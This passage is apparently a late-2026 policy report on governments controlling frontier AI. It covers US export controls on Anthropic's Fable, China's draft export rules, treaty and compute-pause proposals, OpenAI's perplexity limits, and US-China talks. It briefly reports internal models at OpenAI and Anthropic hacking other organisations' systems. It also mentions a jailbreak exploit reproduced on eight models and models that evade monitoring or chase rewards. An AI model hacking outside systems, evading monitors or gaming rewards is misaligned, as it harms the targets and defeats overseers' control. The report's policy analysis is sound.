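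Classifying the tests themselves makes sense, because a list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers. It is harder to see why a small developer should have to ask officials whether the framework applies to it, or why companies that agreed to follow the framework could not keep a copy.

### Is this "soft nationalization"?

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government was unlikely to take over AI developers outright. They expected it to gain control gradually through a mix of policies, while the companies stayed privately owned.

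This describes some of June's events well. Officials influenced when two companies sold their best models and to whom. They also obtained a new safeguard, staff time and computing power from Anthropic. The June 30 settlement fits best, because the government suspended a product, then restored it in return for promises about future models, and kept the power to suspend it again. Congress had not passed a law requiring any of those promises.

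The term "nationalization" is misleading in other respects. The government did not take shares or profits, appoint managers, or decide what either company should research. Drug regulators also decide whether a company may sell its product, and few people would call that nationalization. But drug companies can read the law and the standards they have to meet, while Anthropic received an order with no explanation of what would end it.

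Government control also hasn't grown steadily since June. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord with the White House that the president described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On December 3 they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with a committee of each company's board aiming to review compliance by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). None of these steps gives officials a say over release dates. Cheng and Katzke's idea is more useful as a list of a government's tools than as a forecast that it will keep using more of them.

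### Was it right to act quickly and in private?

The main argument for a private letter is speed. An ordinary rule can take months, and a model that helps hackers could do great damage before the rule took effect. Attackers would also have learned where to look from a public notice describing the jailbreak. The administration official who spoke to Axios in June wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. A government can also reverse a decision made by letter as quickly as it made it.

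OpenAI's experience offers some support for private talks. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But he did not say what the changes were, and he had an interest in good relations with officials who might review OpenAI's next model.

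The benefit of taking Anthropic's Fable offline is doubtful. Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' exploit demonstration on eight other models, including several of its own older ones and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, and found that all eight could produce the same result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others can check. If the finding is right, taking Fable offline did little to keep that ability from attackers. Officials might still have feared that someone would soon find a much broader jailbreak and unlock everything Mythos could do. Anthropic replied that no developer can currently rule that out, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models.

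Withholding a model also hurts the people who would use it for defence. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that government control over access "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others, and should not become the norm. Organisations had been using Mythos to find flaws in their software before criminals did, and the government's order stopped that work for two weeks.

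There is also a free-market objection to having officials approve each customer. About 20 companies get a better tool than their competitors for two weeks, for reasons nobody else can examine. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that such unpredictable policy confuses markets and harms investors. Two weeks is a short head start, but the damage would grow if every release required this approval.

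Anthropic also had reason to suspect political motives. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export order. The later request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI got gentler treatment.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and transparent process set out in law, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to create one. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that, until then, BIS could publish a temporary control that states which technical abilities trigger it. A sensible law could still let officials suspend a model overnight, provided they gave the developer their evidence within days.

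### What allies could decide

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government both tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, which is the clearest example of more than one government taking part. Anthropic did not say whether the two governments' testers shared results. CAISI's access to other developers has also grown, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An allied government that wants CAISI's findings has to rely on Washington to share them or make its own arrangements with the companies.

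Helping to test a model did not give Britain a say in who could use it. The June 12 letter made no exception for allies, so under its terms British government testers who were not US citizens or residents would have needed a US licence to keep using Fable. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions any allied government taking part in imposing or lifting the controls.

American organisations also regained access to Mythos first. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore access for more partners, including those abroad. A foreign bank or power company in the programme could not regain access by appealing to its own government, because that government had no authority over the list.

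Allied leaders concluded that they depended too much on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the G7 that the shutdown was a warning about relying on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI. Building an alternative would take years and a lot of computing power. In the meantime, a government might do better to negotiate a place on the next list of trusted partners, but it may never have seen the framework it would be bargaining over. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that allies outside the process would have to guess how it works.

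The events of June were therefore American decisions that affected other countries, like the chip rules. The US government may still have briefed a few close allies in confidence. A more collaborative arrangement might let allied power companies and hospitals get a model on the same day as their American counterparts, or let several countries accept one institute's test results.

### China's draft controls

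On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which let one company's software send requests to another's model.

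Under the Chinese draft, a German manufacturer using a restricted Chinese model could keep sending queries to servers in China, but the developer would need permission to install the model in a data centre near Frankfurt. Lutnick's letter stopped remote queries as well. The Chinese draft is therefore closer than the letter to BIS's traditional position on remote use.

The exemption lets Chinese companies keep selling to foreign customers while the weights stay in China. It would do little to stop a foreign user from misusing or distilling a model. The draft therefore seems better suited to protecting Chinese technology than to preventing harm abroad. The commerce ministry said preventing misuse was one of its aims, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

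Technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, so even a light licensing process could let Beijing delay an important release. The American framework, by contrast, does not cover open models.

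## What plans exist for governments to guide frontier AI together?

The United States and China each acted mostly alone in the controls they announced in 2026. Researchers have drawn up several plans for governments to act together, and in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits to other developers, but none of these plans is in force. Any such plan has to settle who belongs, what the members control, how they enforce it, why anyone would join, and how much the public must know.

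### Belfield's four institutions

One of the most detailed plans borrows from the rules for nuclear energy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes four institutions, each of which would make the next easier to build.

| Institution | Members | What it controls | Enforcement | Reason to join | What must be public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules | Developers and data centres in one country | Very large training runs and the release of the models | The regulator refuses approval or access to chips | Developers need chips | The rules, and a summary of test results |
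| International AI agency | Probably US allies, without China | Common safety standards | Audits, remote monitoring, later inspections | Assurance that others are not cutting corners | The standards, but not company secrets |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing countries and certified buyers | Exports of the most advanced AI chips | Members refuse to export | A steady supply of chips | The conditions for certification |
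| Allied project | The United States, allied democracies and companies | The largest training runs | The US government secures the site | Shared costs and access to the models | The project's existence and budget |

The domestic rules would first require companies to tell their government about any planned training run above 10^26 operations. Later, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, much as regulators approve rocket launches. Auditors would check large data centres for undeclared runs. A government could also stop an uncooperative company from buying enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

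The international agency would grow out of the government institutes that already test AI models. If those institutes agreed on the best way to test for a particular danger, and each government required that test, it would become an international standard. Inspections would come much later. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about 13 years after its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections.

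The Secure Chips Agreement resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries export nuclear material only to buyers that accept safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries whose AI regulation the agency had certified. The agreement needs only the few countries that supply the chips and the chipmaking machines to join. Stockpiling chips would not help an excluded country for long, because they become outdated within a few years.

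In the allied project, governments and companies would share the cost of training the largest models on clusters inside the United States. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help pay for an American-led design. The US government would probably make the final decisions, but allies could object or leave. Belfield ranks the allied project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility.

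Once countries had their own rules, the agency could harmonise them. Chip exporters would use the agency's certificates to decide whom to supply, which would give other countries a reason to seek certification. The allied project could then train under the agency's standards, and its records of each run might reassure rivals.

Belfield expects critics to say that the chip agreement would, like the NPT, divide the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. But export controls already exclude countries, and certification would at least offer them a way in. The conditions that the American rule of November 2026 attaches to chips concern prohibited users, not whether a country regulates its own frontier developers. A harder problem with Belfield's agreement is that a certified country would expect chips even when American officials preferred to refuse.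 In return, the United States would get more reliable help from the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines, though it already gets much of that help by applying pressure.

### A joint project for mid-sized economies

The blueprint from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative is mainly about dependence on the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies with useful AI resources ("bridge powers") to build frontier models together. The partnership would control its own chips, data and models, and would restrict nobody else. It would therefore need less enforcement than a limit on training, but members would have to keep paying and agree on who could use the results.

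The blueprint projects that the hardware for the leading training cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Five countries sharing that cost equally would each pay about $4 billion, plus ongoing research costs. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Members could also share the cost of expert-labeled data, which is among the most expensive training material.

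According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how many are available, because it includes researchers who left those countries long ago and have well-paid jobs in California.

Countries would join to secure access to frontier AI that no foreign government could cut off. Importing American models is cheaper, and a country can also adopt open-weight models, but the blueprint warns that national security agencies may stop developers from publishing the best ones. The case for joining looks stronger now than when the blueprint appeared in November 2025, because foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable seven months later. A project this large would have to be public because parliaments would vote on its funding, but its model weights and security arrangements could stay secret.

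The partnership would still need chips that American companies design. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Washington might see such a project as an attempt to catch up and might try to stop it, and that mid-sized countries cannot risk losing access to American chips and models. These countries could bargain with ASML's machines and other parts of the chip supply chain. But Belfield calls a project without the United States very much a second-best option, partly because East Asian allies rely on American military protection. The blueprint would also spread access to frontier AI without slowing its development, and adding another competitor might even speed it up.

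### A pause button in the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". An international body, or a group of governments that trust one another, would set a limit on training runs, enforced partly inside the chips.

In one version, called offline licensing, each chip is licensed to perform a set number of operations. After that, it slows down sharply or stops until its owner obtains a new licence. The licence can arrive on physical media, so this works without an internet connection. Officials could pause training by declining to renew licences.

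A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor that counts the chip's operations. These processors would pass digital receipts to one another, and adding up the receipts would give the total computing used to train a model. The plan also includes a registry of chips, checks on cloud companies' customers, and limits on production and exports.

Developers could install offline licensing through a software update within about a year, but a well-funded government could probably bypass it. The tamper-proof version would be much harder to defeat, but it needs several years of research and new or modified chips. A developer could also split one large training run into many small ones, each within its chips' limits. Restricting the connections between chips would help less than it once would have, because Google DeepMind researchers have found a way to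 train with about a hundredth as much data passing between sites.

Al Ramiah and colleagues admit these weaknesses and say governments should use several methods together, starting with the quickest. They do not assume that governments will want to take part. A country might join because it feared uncontrolled AI and wanted proof that its rivals had stopped too. To trust that proof, it would need to examine the design of the processor that does the counting, so the plan calls for an open design. Whoever issued the licences would hold great power over other countries' data centres. Requiring several governments to approve each refusal would limit abuse of that power, but it would let any one of them block a pause.

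### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty. (David Abecassis, who worked on the treaty, is not the Adrien Abecassis of the Oxford blueprint.)

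The United States and China would form its first executive council, and each could veto any decision. Nearly every other country would eventually have to join. The agreement would set these limits on training:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run at the site, and the developer could use only approved methods.
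- Above 10^24, the agreement would ban training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- A developer could add no more than 10^23 operations of post-training to an existing model.

A proposed treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored building. It would also restrict research on better training methods. Members would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and sanctions, and could use military strikes as a last resort.

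The deadlines for registering chips depend on how quickly a cluster could reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would take 11.7 days, so officials would aim to have clusters above that size under monitoring by day 10. A hundred H100s would take 117 days, and the deadline is day 100. No registration deadline could stop a cluster of 100,000 from crossing the limit, since it could do so in under three hours, but a building that large is hard to hide.

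Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual start. The two governments would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, warn each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential reports on their most significant systems. Negotiated limits and trial inspections would come next, followed by the treaty itself. In the last two stages, governments would use the halt to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and then allow it to be built.

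Countries would join the agreement mainly because they feared extinction. Members would also get security and access to AI for permitted uses, and countries that stayed out could face sanctions. The agreement's text and limits would have to be public because companies everywhere would have to obey them, but inspectors would keep training data and code confidential.

The plan leaves the chips running, so a government that decided to break the agreement could move very fast. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that destroying the chips would also destroy the benefits of today's AI. They rely on inspectors to notice quickly and on other governments to respond, which makes the threat of force central to the plan. They also accept that the treaty would give up the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse. They answer that a race would probably leave superintelligence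 under the control of one to ten people.

### Which training runs would these limits catch?

Belfield's threshold is 10^26 operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an example of a ceiling, and the MIRI treaty bans training above 10^24. The difference matters because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this on December 4, 2026, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

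| Training run | Operations | Limit of 10^26 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10^21 | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Misses | Unclear | Very probably catches |

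A company training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 10,000 H100s would need three and a half days at the chips' full speed, and longer in practice. The MIRI treaty would prohibit this training run, while Belfield's rules would not even require the company to notify its government.

The company would still have two legal options under the treaty. It could train a smaller model with just under 10^24 operations and then use 10^23 more for post-training, for a total of a little over a third of the computing it had planned. Or it could post-train an existing model with up to 10^23 operations, starting from one such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The second option starts from a stronger model, so the treaty would come closer to freezing AI at its present level than to reversing it. Inspectors would have to watch for companies that string several post-training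 runs together, since the limit applies to each run.

A limit on operations also misses improvements that need no training, such as better prompting, and it weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that today needs as much computing to train as GPT-4 did would fit under the 10^24 limit in less than three years. They would therefore restrict research too, which many scientists would probably find the hardest part of the treaty to accept.

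### OpenAI's proposal to other developers

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still reliably monitor what a model does. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved.

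The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the logarithm of the score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. On that basis, the figure was about 2.1 tokens for a model with a logarithm of 0.76, which began solving long-standing problems in mathematics.

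Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That uncertainty is a reason to agree on a limit before anyone reaches that range, but it also makes the right number hard to choose. Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

The members would be the leading developers, and they would join because a company that slows down alone falls behind. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it cannot tell whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It has published its own scores despite their commercial value. But the proposal gives governments no specific role, and it leaves open who would check the scores and what would happen to a company that broke the limit, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto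 puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that a limit on perplexity would restrict the wrong models. Perplexity measures the results of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of post-training, to make the model far more capable without improving those predictions.

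Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pre-training score, but their scores on Anthropic's internal ability index rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 in pre-training and 137 on the index, while its o3 scored 0.902 and 149. A limit that stopped models with pre-training scores below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

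Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the score, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures:

- tests of the finished model's abilities
- tests of whether it can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
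- outside auditors working inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one

OpenAI has partly answered this by proposing to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's examples also come mostly from a period when post-training drove progress. The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3.

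Unlike a limit on operations, perplexity would also reflect a better pre-training method that used no extra computing. But it misses the computing that goes into reinforcement learning, which a limit on operations can count. Using both would close some of the gaps, though Kaplan's argument for testing the finished model would still hold.

### What would governments have to do to make the limits hold?

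Governments would first need a fair test for comparing companies' models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code, which rivals cannot use to test theirs. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their error rates per token are not directly comparable. Microsoft's AI chief made a similar objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A public institute could write new test material, keep it secret so that nobody could train on it, and measure errors per byte of text instead of per token. The institute would need access to each model before post-training, which companies guard closely.

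The score improves gradually during pre-training, so an inspector could in principle stop a run as it reached the limit, but somebody would need the legal power to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block training or release. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, but a law would also apply to companies that did not volunteer to delay.

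Governments might also have to change competition law, since rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. And they would need other countries to adopt matching rules, because a limit that applied only in the United States would help developers in China. The companies could start sooner, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of September's voluntary accord with the White House.

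### Do the major powers have a reason to join?

All these plans would work better if the United States and China wanted them to succeed. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that neither currently does. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has little reason to accept an international limit. China cannot accept outsiders examining its model weights and training methods. Both see AI as a source of national advantage.

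Leicht makes a similar argument and adds that governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical product regulation, then nearly failed once national leaders saw AI as an economic and security issue. An international agreement could run into the same trouble each time another government realised how much AI mattered. If so, the obstacle is what governments want, which a better draft would not change.

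Wilkinson and colleagues expect agreements to come after something has gone wrong, citing the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 crash. They recommend preparing treaty texts in separate parts that governments could adopt quickly. Leicht also expects agreements to come after something has gone wrong, in the form of narrow deals on single dangers, like the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, and notes that even that one did not last.

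This criticism applies most to the MIRI treaty and the pause button, since they need both powers. It applies less to the Oxford blueprint, which needs neither, and to Belfield's domestic rules, which a government can adopt alone. The criticism may also be less true of the United States than it was. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Washington has less reason to reject limits on companies' behalf when the companies ask for them, but their requests do not show whether China would accept the same terms.

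The American intervention over Fable in June fits Leicht's expectations fairly well, because officials reacted to one danger after the model was public. Scher and colleagues give the best reason not to rely on reactions like this. If governments waited for a crisis before acting, the dangerous model would already exist, and they would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another.

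Even so, the two sides recommend some of the same early steps, including direct communication between officials and better information about what developers are doing. Governments could take many of these steps informally, but they would need public law to compel companies or spend large sums.

| Element | How it could begin informally | When it would need public law |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing model test results | Testing institutes sign a memorandum | When developers must submit their models |
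| Warnings before large training runs | Officials tell each other over a secure line | When companies must report their plans |
| Register of advanced chips | A few chipmakers and cloud companies share records | When every owner must report |
| Chips only for certified countries | Officials apply shared criteria to licence decisions | When countries need fixed conditions and a right to appeal |
| Joint frontier project | Governments plan a pilot | When they commit large public funds |
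| Limits on training or ability | Developers make matching promises | When the limits bind every developer |
| Licences built into chips | Companies test them in their own data centres | When every new chip must have them |
| Inspections of data centres | Owners invite foreign visitors | When inspectors need a right of entry |
| Restrictions on AI research | Companies agree not to publish some methods | When researchers could face penalties |

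## Could the United States and China hold back AI without a treaty?

The most ambitious plans depend on the United States and China, and neither currently wants a treaty that would slow its own developers. They could still hold back in less formal ways. Each could adopt a limit it wants for its own reasons, and the two could announce their limits together. Experts could prepare narrow understandings in private for officials to take up later. Or the United States could slow down alone, hoping that Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too.

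### Limits that both governments already want

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) treats this as a model for AI. Each government kept humans in control because it thought this was a good idea, not because the other promised to do the same. Diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

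This kind of parallel restraint is more stable than tacit restraint because it does not depend on the other side. A government has little reason to break a rule it would follow anyway, but announcing such a rule may also change very little.

Each side can still learn something about the other's thinking from an announcement, and officials can build on it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed extending the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and adding more detailed rules, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

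MacCarthy and Schonander want the new US-China talks on AI to work in a similar way. Technical officials would compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. The talks would leave out chip export controls, China's policy on open models and Chinese access to American models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further and produce an agreement that constrains Chinese AI development somewhat and American abilities modestly.

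Parallel restraint could delay some releases. Both governments worry about criminals and terrorists getting powerful models, so each might require several weeks of testing before a developer releases a model that is very good at hacking. Parallel restraint is much less suited to slowing training, because each government sees an advantage in having the better model and would want something in return for giving up that advantage.

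### What unofficial talks can prepare

Official talks between the two countries often fail for reasons that have little to do with their subject. In 2022 China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The United States sent technical experts to the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The two governments did not hold another AI dialogue until September 2026.

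Meanwhile, experts kept meeting in unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call Track II. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. Participants can raise awkward ideas without committing their governments. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant recalls Americans suggesting that both countries eventually build a forced shutdown switch into frontier systems. Others proposed cooperating on tests and standards while each side kept its core models secret.

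The same participant noticed that the two sides meant different things by "AI safety". The Americans were mainly concerned with catastrophic risks and losing control of future systems, while the Chinese talked more about existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. It is better to discover this difference in private, before the two presidents make promises about AI safety.

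Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that the main obstacles to cooperating against AI misuse are political. Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. Researchers also need to be able to meet without worrying that doing so will make their next trip abroad harder. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, suggests that the governments begin by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

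Kimmel surveyed 13 people about what official talks might achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six worked on AI safety in unofficial dialogues. Respondents rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

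Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk. The other was using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Four areas did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
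- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

None of these concerns how fast frontier AI advances.

The survey is too small to give reliable scores, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. The former officials were also all American, so their ratings are a guess at what Chinese negotiators would accept. Still, the people who had negotiated with China were less hopeful than the others, and their pessimism has some basis in history. In 2015 the two governments promised not to hack for trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

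### Would China slow down if only the United States did?

In mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay, the author suggests that slowing American models might be enough to slow AI everywhere, with no treaty. The argument has four premises:

1. American developers lead, and Chinese developers follow.
2. Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models.
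3. If Americans released better models more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too.
4. Chinese developers could not make up the difference through their own work quickly enough to take the lead.

The American lead is fairly short. Geopolitechs collected estimates from spring 2026. Among them, CAISI, the US government's testing body, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, and Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about seven months. Sebastian Raschka later calculated from benchmark scores that, on December 3, 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public closed models. The methods differ, so the gap may have shrunk less than these figures suggest.

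The size of the lead also depends on the task. On a test of fixing real software problems, the top American models scored 79.2% and the top Chinese models 78.8%, but the gap was wider on expert-level work. President Trump said in September that the United States led by "at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is a much larger lead than most other estimates give.

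It is much less clear how far Chinese progress depends on distilling American models. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, White House officials publicly accused Chinese developers of copying American models. The US government issued a formal warning in September, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions, which China's commerce ministry condemned as a double standard.

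These accusations do not show how much the copying contributed. *America First* relies mostly on social media posts, including one researcher's rough estimate for Kimi K3, and describes its own argument as speculation. Reuters reported in November that one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The steady lag of a few months is consistent with copying, but also with Chinese teams using similar methods with less computing power.

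Chinese developers also do original work. The essay acknowledges that they pioneered several techniques that American companies now use. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that Chinese developers adapted to chip controls partly by improving their software.

Suppose Chinese developers could advance at half the American frontier's usual speed without copying American models. If American developers stopped completely, the Chinese would close a seven-month gap in 14 months and a three-month gap in six. They might catch up sooner by copying the American models already available. If American developers slowed to half their usual speed, the gap would stay about the same, except for whatever the Chinese gained by copying. The case for a moderate slowdown is therefore much stronger than the case for a long halt.

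China's shortage of advanced chips might make its independent progress slower than this. That would be a reason to expect a longer American lead even if copying matters very little.

*America First* suggests that American companies could release new abilities more slowly but preserve their lead by continuing to improve their models internally. The frontier would still keep advancing, however, and internal models can be dangerous too. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. If the companies slowed their internal work to reduce that danger, they would use up their lead.

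The essay proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models. This would help a great deal, though researchers would probably need training records that Chinese companies have little reason to share. A partial test is possible without them. If American companies kept their best models private for several months, outsiders could see whether Chinese models improved more slowly.

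### What the 2026 summits produced

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments gave different amounts of detail about AI each time.

| Summit | Chinese account | American account | Left unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | Nothing explicit in the meeting readout; four days later, confirmation of a dialogue on AI | Nothing explicit in the meeting readout; Bessent described a protocol on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Agenda and participants |
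| Washington, September 23–25 | A continuing dialogue, with the next exchange in November; a channel for AI incidents | A dialogue and an incident channel; agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Who runs the channel and what counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | Closer communication about AI safety; AI to remain under human control | Bessent described an understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions | How the military understanding would work |

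CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither May readout mentioned technology. On May 19, China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to hold AI talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but gave no agenda. Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months.

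The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Attaching AI to the trade talks lets senior officials discuss it regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the discussion of AI risks.

At the Washington summit, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to "AI" throughout and does not mention the agreement on terminology that the White House reported. Both sides left out more important details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

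Those details matter because a hotline can go unanswered. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon entered American airspace, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. A warning about an AI system could be even more sensitive. If an American model attacked a Chinese power grid by accident, US officials would have to admit it quickly and persuade their counterparts that nobody had ordered it.

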